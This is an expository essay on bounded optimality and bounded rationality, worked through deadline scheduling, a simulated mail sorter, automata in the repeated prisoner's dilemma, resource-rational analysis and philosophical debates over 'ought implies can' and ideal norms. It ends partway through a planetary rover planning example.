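Perfect rationality uses the same score but maximises it over all agent functions, including those outside Feasible(M), so there may be no program that achieves it. Bounded optimality is always achievable if L is finite, as it is for any machine with a finite memory. At least one program in a finite L has the highest score, and the machine can run it because L contains only programs for that machine.

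When there are infinitely many programs to choose from, there may be no best one. For example, the memory machines that rarely leave their end states can get arbitrarily close to a lower limit on error, but none of them reaches it.

A bounded-optimal program can still perform badly. For example, the best chess program for a computer with 100 bytes of memory would play terribly.

### Racing a deadline

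Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simple agent that has a set of ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure has a running time t and a quality q, the expected reward from the action it recommends. A program is a list of procedures that the agent runs one after another. When the agent has to act, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished, and it gets no reward if none has.

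Suppose there are three procedures.

| Procedure | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| Middle | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time (Theorem 1). With a six-second deadline, that is the middle procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the reward by c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value of q − ct (Theorem 2). With c = 0.05, the three procedures are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the agent should run the slow one.

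Suppose the agent doesn't know the deadline in advance and only receives a signal when it arrives. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds.

- The slow procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- The middle procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5 and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Running all three in order completes the quick one after 2 seconds and the middle one after 7. The slow one would finish after 14 seconds, which is always too late. The score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

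The highest-quality procedure is therefore not the best one to run. The tie at 0.25 occurs because all three procedures have the same quality per second. Running the quick one first gives the agent something to act on while the middle one runs, but delays the middle one, and here the two effects cancel. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it before the middle one would score 0.30, better than any procedure alone.

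With many procedures, the designer needs a systematic way to find the best list. There is no point in running a worse procedure after a better one, so the designer only has to consider lists in order of increasing quality. Let S(i, t) be the best score of any list that ends with procedure i at time t, and P(t) the probability that the deadline has arrived by then. Adding procedure i after procedure k raises the quality from qₖ to qᵢ whenever the deadline comes later than t, so

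S(i, t) = max over k of [ S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) · (1 − P(t)) ]

A computer can fill in this table starting with the earliest times. With 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, there are about a trillion ordered lists, but filling in the table takes only about 1.3 million steps.

A designer who has to learn the procedures from experience can still come close to the optimum. Suppose the quality of each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 below the best program built in this way.

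### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before the current one has been sent to a bin, so that arrival is the deadline. The designer can choose from 40 neural networks with running times of 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent for one second, 93 per cent for three and 99 per cent for five. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin immediately.

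They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule picks the network that would finish before the next letter arrives half the time, and the other picks the one that would do so 90 per cent of the time. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7 per cent higher on the same hardware. At slower arrival rates, much of the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer letters, because a quick network had usually produced some answer before the next letter arrived.

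In another test, the gaps between letters became more irregular while their average stayed at 20 seconds. The sequence performed almost the same, and its lead over the best single network grew.

The 7 per cent figure depends on an assumed accuracy curve and on how the score weights accuracy, rejections and speed, so a real sorting office might gain more or less. Russell and Subramanian mention a real machine of the time that used a single network on a chip, but they did not test their design on it. The simulation does show that a designer can improve an agent by optimising its program without making the machine faster.

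### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Exact bounded optimality is a demanding goal, since a program can fail to achieve it by wasting one instruction. Computer scientists face the same problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality similarly. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

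V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is the same machine running k times as fast. In other words, a faster machine would be enough to make the program's worst case as good as any other program's. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because many programs decide for themselves when to stop, and a later answer may be worth less.

This weaker standard allows a program that works for many deadlines. Russell and Subramanian build it by finding the best program for a known deadline of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and running these programs one after another. With the three procedures above, the sequence is nothing, quick, quick, slow, and so on.

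The universal program needs a machine four times as fast to be sure of matching a program designed for a particular deadline. Suppose the specialised program acts after t seconds. One of the universal program's stages has a deadline between t and 2t seconds, so that stage does at least as well. All the stages through that one take less than 4t seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast completes them within t seconds. If the programs in the stages are only asymptotically optimal, the required speed-up is four times the largest that any of them needs.

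In the example with a random deadline within ten seconds, the universal program scores 0.16 on the original machine, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes the quick procedure after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds, and it scores 0.55. A program designed for the faster machine and this deadline would score 0.58, so the universal program does nearly as well once the machine is fast enough.

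If a signal announces the deadline, the universal program stops when the signal arrives. If the reward instead falls with every second, the program cannot calculate when to stop without being given the rate at which it falls. Russell and Subramanian therefore give the program an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing, and it stops when it has an answer of at least that quality. They set the level by calculating the quality that the specialised program achieves, so the designer still has to solve the specialised problem.

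### Saving the results of earlier work

The mail sorter starts afresh with each letter, but many agents can store results and reuse them. Schoppers made a similar case for reaction plans, which use memory to save time. Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) gives a general account of trading memory for time. Sunehag calls retained information "work-reducing" if it lowers the minimum work needed for the same result. For example, a chess program's endgame table replaces a long search with a lookup. Hashlife does something similar for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule. It stores blocks of cells with their later states, so it doesn't have to simulate the same block again.

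Sunehag defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. A system with less grasp may still succeed by "grind", or doing much more work. An ability's acquisition depth is the least work needed to reach a state that has the ability. These measures separate the work of building a resource from the work of using it. For example, an endgame table takes a great deal of work to build but very little to consult, and playing games is not the most efficient way to build one.

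Whether to build such a resource depends on how often the agent will use it. Suppose a table takes 900 units of work to build and reduces the work on each later task from 10 units to 1. After 100 tasks, it has saved as much work as it took to build, though this takes longer if the agent also has to maintain it. An agent that expects only 50 such tasks should keep calculating each answer. An agent that considers one task at a time would never build the table, even with a million tasks ahead, because the table saves only 9 units on any one task. Bounded optimality handles this case correctly because it evaluates a program on everything the agent does.

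Language-model agents can store work in their trained weights or in files. Sunehag points out that a note or test saved during one task may help with later ones, but that finding and reading it also takes work. Solving a problem does not always produce something reusable. Sunehag cites OpenAI's report of September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents took 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician who reads such a proof may or may not find a method that makes the next problem easier. A paper posted the next day used a language model to examine the computer-checkable version of this proof and built on it to prove a further result.

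The framework is new, and it mainly contributes definitions and theorems rather than a method for deciding what to save. Russell and Subramanian had left a related problem open. An agent that learns but has too little memory to keep everything useful may have no stable best configuration, and may need to keep rewriting itself as its knowledge becomes obsolete.

### When limits change which strategy is best

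In the examples so far, a tighter limit lowers the best achievable score. When several agents interact, limits can also raise that score by changing which strategies are stable. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

A player scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Both should defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. In every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player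 can gain by changing only their own, both players defect in every round. Each scores 100 in total instead of the 300 they would get by always cooperating.

Now suppose each player must use a finite automaton with at least 2 but fewer than 100 states. One such automaton plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. According to the lecture notes *Rationality and Complexity*, two players using tit-for-tat are then in equilibrium.

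Against tit-for-tat, the only profitable departure from constant cooperation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301 instead of 300. Tit-for-tat punishes any earlier defection. Defecting in the last two rounds, for example, earns 4 + 1 = 5 in those rounds instead of 6. An automaton whose partner always cooperates receives the same input every round, so it needs 99 different cooperating states to count the rounds and one more state in which to defect. With fewer than 100 states, an automaton that cooperates for 99 rounds must return to an earlier cooperating state by the last round, and then it never defects.

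With 100 or more states, a player can count to the end, and tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium. But players with much larger automata can still come close to full cooperation. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, describes his result from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). If both players may use up to n³ states, or any other fixed power of n, in a game of n rounds, there is an equilibrium in randomised strategies whose average payoff is as close as desired to that of full cooperation, provided the game is long enough. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis announced in *On complexity as bounded rationality* (1994) that they had extended this to any number of states that grows more slowly than exponentially with n.

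Their proof gives the players something to remember, so that they have too few states left for counting:

1. Each player begins with a random string of moves, called a business card, which the other must memorise.
2. The players even out any difference in score that this caused.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch, then play back the two cards in combined form to prove that they still remember them, and repeat.
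4. If either player departs from the plan, the other defects for the rest of the game.

*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to a wide class of two-player games and shows that only one of the two players needs such a limit. The limit must be less than exponential, because an automaton with 2ⁿ − 1 states can have a separate state for each possible history of the other player's moves, so it can play any strategy. The backward argument then applies again. If two players replaced their 99-state automata with ones of about 10³⁰ states, their equilibrium payoffs would fall from 300 each to 100 each.

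The limits make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both players to defect in every round. The results are also weak evidence about why people cooperate in experiments with a known last round. People can count 100 rounds with pencil and paper, and they don't exchange random strings before they cooperate. The results matter for bounded optimality because they show that the best program for one agent can depend on the limits of the agents it meets.

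Memory has a different effect when the players are opponents. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that a player with n states can protect themselves almost perfectly by repeating a random sequence of n choices, unless the opponent has exponentially many states. An opponent with far more states than that can eventually learn to win nearly every round, but a moderate advantage in memory gives almost no benefit.

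### Can anyone find the best program?

Bounded optimality guarantees that the best program can run, but the designer still has to find it. The mail sorter was easy to design because the designer only had to arrange 40 ready-made networks. Even for lists of this kind, John Binder showed in 1994 that some cases require exponentially many questions if the designer can learn about the deadline only by asking for the probability that it arrives before a given time. Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for richer sets of programs.

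Games with several agents can be harder still. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that, under a standard conjecture, finding even an approximate equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game with three players is intractable. Good equilibria may therefore exist without anyone having an efficient general method for finding one.

One reply is that the agent doesn't have to do the search. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that evolution, learning and childhood development have already produced good methods for most human decisions, so a person can usually apply a simple rule without working out why it is good. Similarly, a designer can do the search once in advance. As with the regress argument, this reply is weaker for unfamiliar situations. Lieder and Griffiths add that evolution and learning are also limited, so we should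 not expect the resulting rules to be perfect.

The reply seems adequate if bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs. It is weaker if the standard is meant to guide a designer, who also has limited time and can follow an instruction such as "use the best program you can find in a month", but not "use the best program". The asymptotic standard helps somewhat because it accepts many more programs.

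### Where does the machine end?

The definition divides an agent into a fixed machine and a program that could have been different, but physical agents don't always come divided this way. Suppose a language model gives a foolish answer because of its trained weights. If the weights are part of the machine and only the prompt can vary, the agent may be bounded-optimal, because no prompt would have produced a better answer. If the weights are part of the program, it isn't, because better weights would fit on the same hardware. Sunehag similarly argues that whether a model knows something can depend on whether we mean the model alone or the whole system that prompts it, runs tools and checks its answers.

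The same problem arises with people. A skill that someone could learn in a week seems to be part of the program, but during an exam this afternoon it is as fixed as the speed of their nerves. Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed for each analysis and suggest redoing the analysis if those limits change substantially, for example because of exhaustion or brain development.

The division between program and machine should probably depend on what the person judging the agent can change. A user who can only write prompts should treat the weights as part of the machine, while a company that trains the model should treat them as part of the program. This makes each judgement precise, but an agent is then bounded-optimal only relative to a set of alternatives.

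The details of the machine matter too, as examples from repeated games show. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) compares automata with perceptrons, which are simple neural networks that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. Each kind of machine can play some strategies that the other cannot. Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein showed that players who use the smallest automaton that doesn't reduce their payoff cannot sustain some of the equilibrium payoffs that unlimited players could. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that all those payoffs become possible again if using memory instead lowers a player's payoff and players can use automata that randomise.

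Russell and Subramanian speculate, without offering a proof, that good designs for more complex agents will change little with moderate changes in the machine, as long as the machine is neither so small that every byte matters nor so powerful that it can calculate the ideal action.

### Which environments count?

A program's score also depends on the probabilities p(E), which the designer has to supply. In the example with three procedures, a different range of deadlines changes the scores as follows.

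| Program | Deadline within 4 seconds | Within 10 seconds | Within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The middle procedure is a best program for the ten-second range but earns nothing in the four-second range. Running all three in order is among the best programs in the first two ranges and loses only 0.02 in the third. A designer who is unsure about the deadline should therefore prefer to run all three, although the ten-second range alone gives no reason to.

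If the set of environments is very narrow, we learn almost nothing about good reasoning from the standard. If the mail sorter will only ever handle one letter, its best program immediately outputs that letter's postcode without looking at it, and would be useless in any other sorting office. The set must be wide enough that the program has to respond to what it observes.

Bounded optimality depends on probabilities, a weakness it shares with ordinary expected utility theory. The asymptotic standard also has a worst-case version that doesn't need them, and Russell and Subramanian's universal program works for any distribution of deadlines if the machine is fast enough. But the program still requires information about how good each procedure is, which depends on the environment.

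For people, Lieder and Griffiths propose averaging over all the environments that are consistent with what the person has learned or inherited. In a commentary published with their article, Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues object that people often can't assign the probabilities this requires. Someone choosing a house may not know how much a difference of $800 matters when houses cost $250,000, yet be nearly certain that they can't afford a $900,000 house. The objection is convincing as a description of how people think. A modeller can still use probabilities to assess which vague rules of thumb work well, but the quality of that assessment depends on how well the modeller understands the situations people face.

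### Is every behaviour optimal for some machine?

If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal, whatever it does. So one can make any behaviour look optimal by inventing a suitable machine. This would be a serious problem for psychologists who use bounded optimality to explain human behaviour.

Lieder and Griffiths call their version resource-rational analysis. They assume that a brain B can run some set of heuristics H, or simple methods of deciding, and look for the one with the best balance of results and effort:

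h* = argmax_{h ∈ H} ( E[utility of the result] − E[cost] )

A researcher first describes the problem that people need to solve. The researcher then assumes a set of basic mental operations and, for each one, how much a person gives up by not using the same time and mental resources for something else. Next, the researcher derives the best method that uses these operations and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

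The approach can explain some apparent mistakes. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 may take the second of seven gambles without looking at the remaining five, because all its prizes exceed $5. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Andrew Caplin and colleagues showing that this kind of satisficing, with an adaptive aspiration level, is the best strategy for certain problems in which gathering information uses time or other resources.

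The method can also find that people fall short of the optimum. In some experiments, people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, and they earn more by deciding quickly and accurately. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen reported in 2014 that people collected more evidence before answering than would maximise their reward per second. This counts against the idea that the method will find any behaviour optimal. But a modeller could make this behaviour optimal by assuming that people dislike errors for their own sake, a revision that the last step of the method allows.

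Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make this criticism in another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, objecting that the method does not restrict what a modeler can count as a limit. A model of decision-making may assume that time is scarce, a model of memory that storage is scarce, and a model of language that effort in speaking is scarce. Explanations in different areas may then have nothing in common, and each may fit its own data too easily. Bates, Sims and Jacobs propose using the same limit everywhere, the number of bits that a mental process can carry.

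A single limit would make the theory easier to refute. It works well for perception and memory but less well for reasoning, for the reason the encrypted forecast illustrated.

Lieder and Griffiths recognise that researchers could invent limits to fit the data. They argue that researchers should measure a person's limits independently, for example by testing memory or processing speed in a separate task. When that is impossible, researchers should judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain. In the deadline example, an observer might suggest that someone always uses the quick procedure because they can't run the others. The observer could check this by giving the person ten uninterrupted seconds and asking for the slow procedure's answer.

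This answers the objection in principle, because we can't make up a machine's limits once we have measured them. Lieder and Griffiths admit that such measurements are difficult and often need further assumptions, which makes their models hard to refute in practice. They write that, at worst, the approach could become a template for "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations" than the models it was meant to replace.

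## Does an unimplementable rule still say what an agent ought to do?

Bounded optimality replaces a rule that no agent can follow with the best program the agent's machine can run. Whether agents need a replacement depends on whether the original rule ever applied to them. The principle that an agent ought to do something only if it can, which philosophers call "ought implies can", suggests that it didn't. No real agent can maximise expected utility in every decision, so by this principle it is false that real agents ought to do so.

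The principle is plausible for physical acts. As Thorstad (2023) points out in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, nobody is required to lift a five-ton boulder, because nobody can. Thorstad thinks the same applies to reasoning too complex for us to carry out. But the argument is valid only if "can" has the same meaning throughout.

### Two meanings of "can"

Someone who doesn't know the safe's combination of 40 binary digits can still open it by luck, since they are able to type any of the roughly one trillion possible sequences, including the right one. But they don't know any method that would open the safe today.

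The same is true of a chess player who wants to play the best move. That move is one of about 30 legal moves, so the player can make it. Even a program that picks moves at random could play a perfect 40-move game, with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁹ if each position has only one best move.

If "can" includes succeeding by luck, the argument fails, because real agents can do what the ideal rule requires. If "can" means having a known method, no real agent can follow the rule, but the principle then implies that an agent is never required to do anything it has no method of finding. That is much less obvious than the claim about the boulder. We might tell a lost driver that they should have turned left, even though they had no way of knowing, and still not blame them for turning right. "Ought" seems to have two uses, identifying the best option and guiding or judging the person who chooses.

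In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) explains how both uses can be correct. Kerry's library books are due at 6 p.m., so she ought to return them by then. But it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These statements are compatible because a person ought to do whatever is best among the possibilities we treat as open, and we treat fewer as open in the second statement.

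Carr applies this to rational belief and suggests that some of it extends to rational choice. The ideal rule identifies what is best if we don't treat the agent's mental limits as fixed, while other norms identify what is best when some of those limits are fixed. On this view, if "ought" takes the agent's limits into account, the argument is right that a limited agent ought to do something other than carry out the ideal calculation. But it doesn't show that the ideal rule is mistaken about what the agent ought to do in the sense that doesn't treat those limits as fixed.

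Carr also describes a disorder in which people believe that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, whatever proof they see. They can't believe otherwise, yet we still consider the belief irrational. This counts against the principle if "can" means "can, with this illness", but not against a weaker version, because these people have the concepts needed to form the right belief.

### A standard that need not be a method

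According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, discusses the objection that trying to apply this theory can defeat its purpose. For example, someone who sees a man drowning and stops to compare the consequences of helping and not helping has in effect decided to let him drown.

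Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) argued that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Act-utilitarianism can be true even if comparing consequences is a bad way to decide. By the theory's own standard, rescuing the man at once was right and stopping to calculate was wrong. The same distinction applies to expected utility, which an agent can fail to maximise because it spends too long trying to calculate it.

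A standard can be useful even if nobody can meet it in time. After a chess game, players can compare their endgame moves with tables of perfect play and discover that a move threw away a win. The move was still an error, even if no human could have found the winning one at the board. Nobody has such a table for the opening position, so the standard of perfect play applies there too, but players can't check their moves against it.

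Bales's reply has the same main limit. In one of Bales's examples, a man in wartime asks whether he should use extra gas to heat his room. The theory correctly answers that he should if and only if doing so would have the best consequences, but he wanted to know whether it would. The reply defends the theory against the objection without helping him.

### Norms that fit the agent's limits

Other philosophers have argued that norms of rationality must take limits into account from the start. Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), required a rational agent to draw some, but not all, of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs. He pointed out that even checking beliefs for consistency can be impossible. With 138 independent beliefs, there are 2¹³⁸ combinations of true and false. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer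 than the age of the universe.

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic determines what follows from a set of beliefs but not what someone should do about it. A person who notices that their beliefs imply something absurd may do better to give up one of the beliefs than to accept the conclusion. They also have good reason to ignore most of the endless trivial consequences of their beliefs, which would only clutter the mind.

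Thorstad's version focuses on how people think rather than on the beliefs they end up with. Many theories require people to update their beliefs as soon as they receive new evidence, which no human can do. To work out how much delay is reasonable, we first have to ask how a person should think about the evidence and then how long that takes, so the norm for the thinking process comes before the norm for the belief.

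In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), Thorstad gives three reasons why simple rules of thumb are often rational. These rules may take much less effort while being nearly as accurate. They may be the only methods a person can use. And they can be more accurate than complex methods even if effort doesn't matter, because a complex method may fit accidental patterns in past data and then predict badly. Thorstad accepts that a good rule of thumb sometimes produces an irrational belief. If the person could have avoided the belief only through wasteful thinking, Thorstad criticises the belief but not the person.

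Carr's main objection is that this approach needs a list of the limits that count, and that there is no principled way to draw one up. We usually excuse people for having a limited memory but not for overrating their own driving. But both failings are common, and people can reduce them with effort. Carr concludes that the line between them depends on convention or context, and that only the ideal norms avoid this problem.

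Carr borrows an example from Sinan Dogramaci in which a fictional version of the mathematician Lagrange infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner could make it, but we would ordinarily say that he isn't justified. Carr's explanation is that people need to be able to rely on what others tell them, so a community does better to accept a small set of simple inferences that its members share, even though this excludes some valid ones.

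Thorstad replies that the dependence on convention comes from Dogramaci's theory of what such judgements are for, not from taking limits into account. One could instead ask which way of thinking would give a person the most accurate beliefs, or the best consequences, given their limits. Neither question depends on what a community has agreed. This seems right, but the answer still depends on which limits we hold fixed. Deciding where an agent's program ends and its machine begins poses the same difficulty, and the best solution to both is probably to treat as fixed whatever the person making the judgement can't change.

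### Approaching the ideal

An ideal that nobody can reach may still be a target. Lyle Zynda argued in 1996 that an unattainable ideal matters if we can define what it means to be closer to it. Otherwise, all we can say is that every real agent falls short of it.

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) develops this idea for degrees of belief, which are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives probability 0.8 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. These add up to 1.4, but coherent probabilities would add up to 1. A bookmaker could charge this person €0.80 for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains and €0.60 for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. The person would pay €1.40 and collect €1 whatever the weather, so they would be certain to lose €0.40.

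Incoherence also makes the person less accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors. If it rains, the errors are 0.2 and 0.6, so the sum is 0.40. The table shows the effects of different changes to the person's probabilities.

| Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | €0.40 |
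| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | €0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | €0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | €0.20 |

Lowering both probabilities by 0.1 makes the person more accurate whatever the weather, and halves the certain loss. Lowering both by 0.2 makes the probabilities coherent and improves accuracy further. So even someone who never becomes fully coherent benefits from getting closer to coherence.

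The last row shows that this doesn't work for every change. Lowering only the second probability halves the certain loss, but makes the person less accurate if it stays dry. According to Staffel, reducing incoherence improves accuracy in every possible case if we use an appropriate measure of distance from the ideal. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, straight-line distance works. By this measure the closest coherent probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and every step directly towards them improves accuracy. If we instead add up the changes to the two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2 are equally close, and moving towards them can reduce accuracy.

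As Konek summarises the result in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, some small change towards coherence is always guaranteed to improve accuracy and reduce the certain loss. Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment to show that coherence makes beliefs better at guiding action.

Finding the right change takes only subtraction in the case of rain and no rain, but it can be difficult in others. *Settling the Unsettled*, a commentary on Staffel's book, mentions someone who gives probability 0.5 to an unproven mathematical statement. To become more coherent, the person should raise this probability if the statement is provable and lower it if it is refutable, but they can't tell which without finding a proof. Staffel's result shows that approaching the ideal would be worthwhile, but it doesn't provide a quick way to do it.

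### When getting closer makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, it is generally no longer best to meet the others. Likewise, if an agent can't follow the whole of an ideal rule, it may not be best to follow the parts it can.

Suppose a farmer can buy flood barriers for a barn and a greenhouse. Each building has a 4 per cent chance of flooding this year, and a flood would do €10,000 of damage. A barrier is therefore worth €400. The barn's barrier costs €300 and the greenhouse's costs €600, so the farmer should buy only the first, for an average gain of €100.

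The farmer makes two mistakes. They think the chance of a flood is only 2 per cent, and they expect €20,000 of damage. Multiplying these figures still gives €400, so the farmer makes the right choice. Here is what happens if they correct one or both mistakes.

| Mistakes corrected | Farmer's estimate of a barrier's value | Barriers bought | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €400 | barn | €100 |
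| Damage only | €200 | neither | €0 |
| Probability only | €800 | both | −€100 |
| Both | €400 | barn | €100 |

If the farmer has no flood records and so can't correct the probability, correcting the damage estimate makes the outcome worse. Correcting only the probability makes it worse still, even though the farmer's beliefs become more accurate. This limits what Staffel's result can show about decisions. More accurate probabilities help an agent that handles everything else correctly, but they can harm an agent whose other mistakes happened to compensate for inaccurate probabilities.

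The farmer has good reason not to keep one mistake deliberately in the hope that it compensates for another. To know that the two cancel out, the farmer would have to know the true probability, and could then correct both. But experience can preserve a useful combination of mistakes without anyone understanding it, for example if farmers who exaggerate the damage tend to stay in business. A reformer who corrects one mistake at a time should therefore check whether the results improve.

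The problem also arises for beliefs alone. Carr suggests that someone who began with unreasonable prior probabilities should not update them by Bayes' rule. Suppose the fruit trader, who knows that one crate in three is sound, had irrationally started with a probability of only 1 per cent that a given crate was sound. If the crate then smelled fresh, Bayes' rule would raise this to about 4 per cent. The trader would do better to break the rule and move to ⅔, the probability they would have reached from a reasonable starting point. Camara's trilemma is a formal case of the same problem, since an agent that can't maximise exactly may have to violate the expected utility axioms to guarantee a reasonable result.

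This shows that counting how many of an ideal's conditions an agent meets is a bad measure of progress, not that approaching the ideal usually does harm. Staffel's measure is better because it tracks a benefit directly, but that benefit is accuracy, and the farmer also cares about money.

### Rules that an agent can use

Holly Smith's *Making Morality Work* examines the view that a moral theory can do its job only if people can use it. Graham (2019), in a review of the book, lists several reasons for this demand. One is that a successful moral life should be open to everyone, and it would be unfair if only well-informed people could apply the true theory. Another is that a theory can't improve people's lives, or produce the acts it recommends, if nobody can apply it.

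Smith (2012), in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, defines usability through what the agent believes. Suppose John's principle is to give his wife a card on their wedding anniversary, and he gives her one today but has the date wrong by a week. He can use the principle in the narrow sense, because he can derive an instruction from it, but not in the broad sense, which requires that the instruction actually conform to the principle. Someone who has no idea what would follow from their options can't use act utilitarianism even in the narrow sense. They can derive "do whatever has the best consequences", but they can't identify an act from that description.

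Smith's solution is to keep the theory as the standard of right and wrong and add a ranked list of decision guides for people who can't apply it directly. In *Moral Decision Guides*, Smith (2022) illustrates this with a well-known case in which Dr. Jill has to treat a patient with a minor skin complaint. One of two drugs, A or C, would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. Drug B would certainly give him partial relief.

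| Treatment | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drug B is certainly not the best treatment, yet almost everyone agrees that Jill should choose it. Maximising expected value leads her to B, whereas doing whatever is most likely to be best would lead her to A or C, which each have an expected value of −25. So an agent that can't identify the best act should not always choose the one most likely to be best.

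Jill's problem would be the same if she had all the data and only lacked time to do the calculation. If she couldn't work out expected values either, she would need a guide further down the list. Smith gives the example of a mayor who doesn't know which budget to cut and does what her predecessor did. Similarly, the nurse with the pharmacologist's chart could use the expected-benefit rule indirectly only if the nurse believed the chart was a suitable guide to it.

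An agent can also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith therefore adds rules for ranking them, further rules for ranking those rules, and so on, and expects that at some level the agent will no longer be uncertain. Graham doubts this, because people may become less certain as the questions become more abstract. Smith accepts that the theory gives no guidance to someone who is uncertain at every level. Clarke-Doane (2021) goes further in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, arguing that no moral theory is usable by everyone in the sense that matters for action.

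Graham also thinks that Smith's definition of usability is too strict, because it requires the agent to be sure that an act has the required feature. Suppose pressing a button has a 50 per cent chance of doing good and otherwise does nothing. Someone who wants to do the most good can decide to press it without being sure it will help. Graham therefore prefers to reject the demand for usability altogether and treat failure to apply the true theory as a deficiency in the agent. But the button is an easy case because pressing it can't do harm. An agent in Jill's position still needs a guide for comparing a small but certain loss with a 50 per cent chance of a very large one, whether or not that guide is part of morality.

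### Improving a plan instead of finding the best one

John Pollock went further and argued that finding the optimum should not be the aim of a decision theory. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, he set out to construct a theory that real agents could implement. An agent that follows this theory chooses plans and acts on them instead of evaluating each act separately.

In *Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock considers a rover exploring an unknown planet. He argues that the rover can't choose well by comparing the expected values of individual plans, because some plans cover much more than others and a new plan can interfere with the ones already adopted. Finding an optimal plan is also intractable. In his alternative, locally global planning, the agent judges a new plan by how much it would improve the master plan, which combines everything the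 agent currently intends to do.

Suppose the rover has 10 units of battery power and can do each of four tasks once.

| Task | Value | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph a crater | 5 | 4 |
| Measure the wind | 2 | 1 |
| Drill a rock | 8 | 7 |
| Test the soil | 6 | 5 |

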